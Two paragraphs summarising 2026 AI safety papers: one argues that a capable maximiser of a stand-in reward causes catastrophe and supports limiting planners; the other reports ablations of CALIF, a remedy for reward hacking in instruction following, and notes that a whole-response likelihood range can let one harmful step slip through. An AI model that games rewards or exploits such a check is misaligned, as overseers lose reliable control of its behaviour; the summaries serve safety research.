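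*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also gives theoretical support for limiting planners in general. It proves, under its assumptions, that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a stand-in reward causes catastrophe unless designers use an astronomical amount of information to specify that reward. If capability is limited enough, even a crude stand-in can improve on the status quo. The paper shows that a suitable stand-in exists but not how to find it, and limiting a planner's capability is different from tying it to a human model.

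*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a practical remedy called CALIF, which trains a language model to satisfy checkable instructions and pays a bonus only if a response's likelihood under a reference model falls within a chosen range. Without the lower limit, the share of constraints satisfied rose by 20.78 points to 43.00, but the quality score fell from 3.98 to 2.16. Without the upper limit, responses became longer and more predictable, and quality fell to 3.51. Of these variants, only the one with both limits improved both constraint satisfaction and quality. The range applies to the likelihood of the whole response, so an otherwise ordinary response could contain one very unlikely and harmful step and still fall within it.
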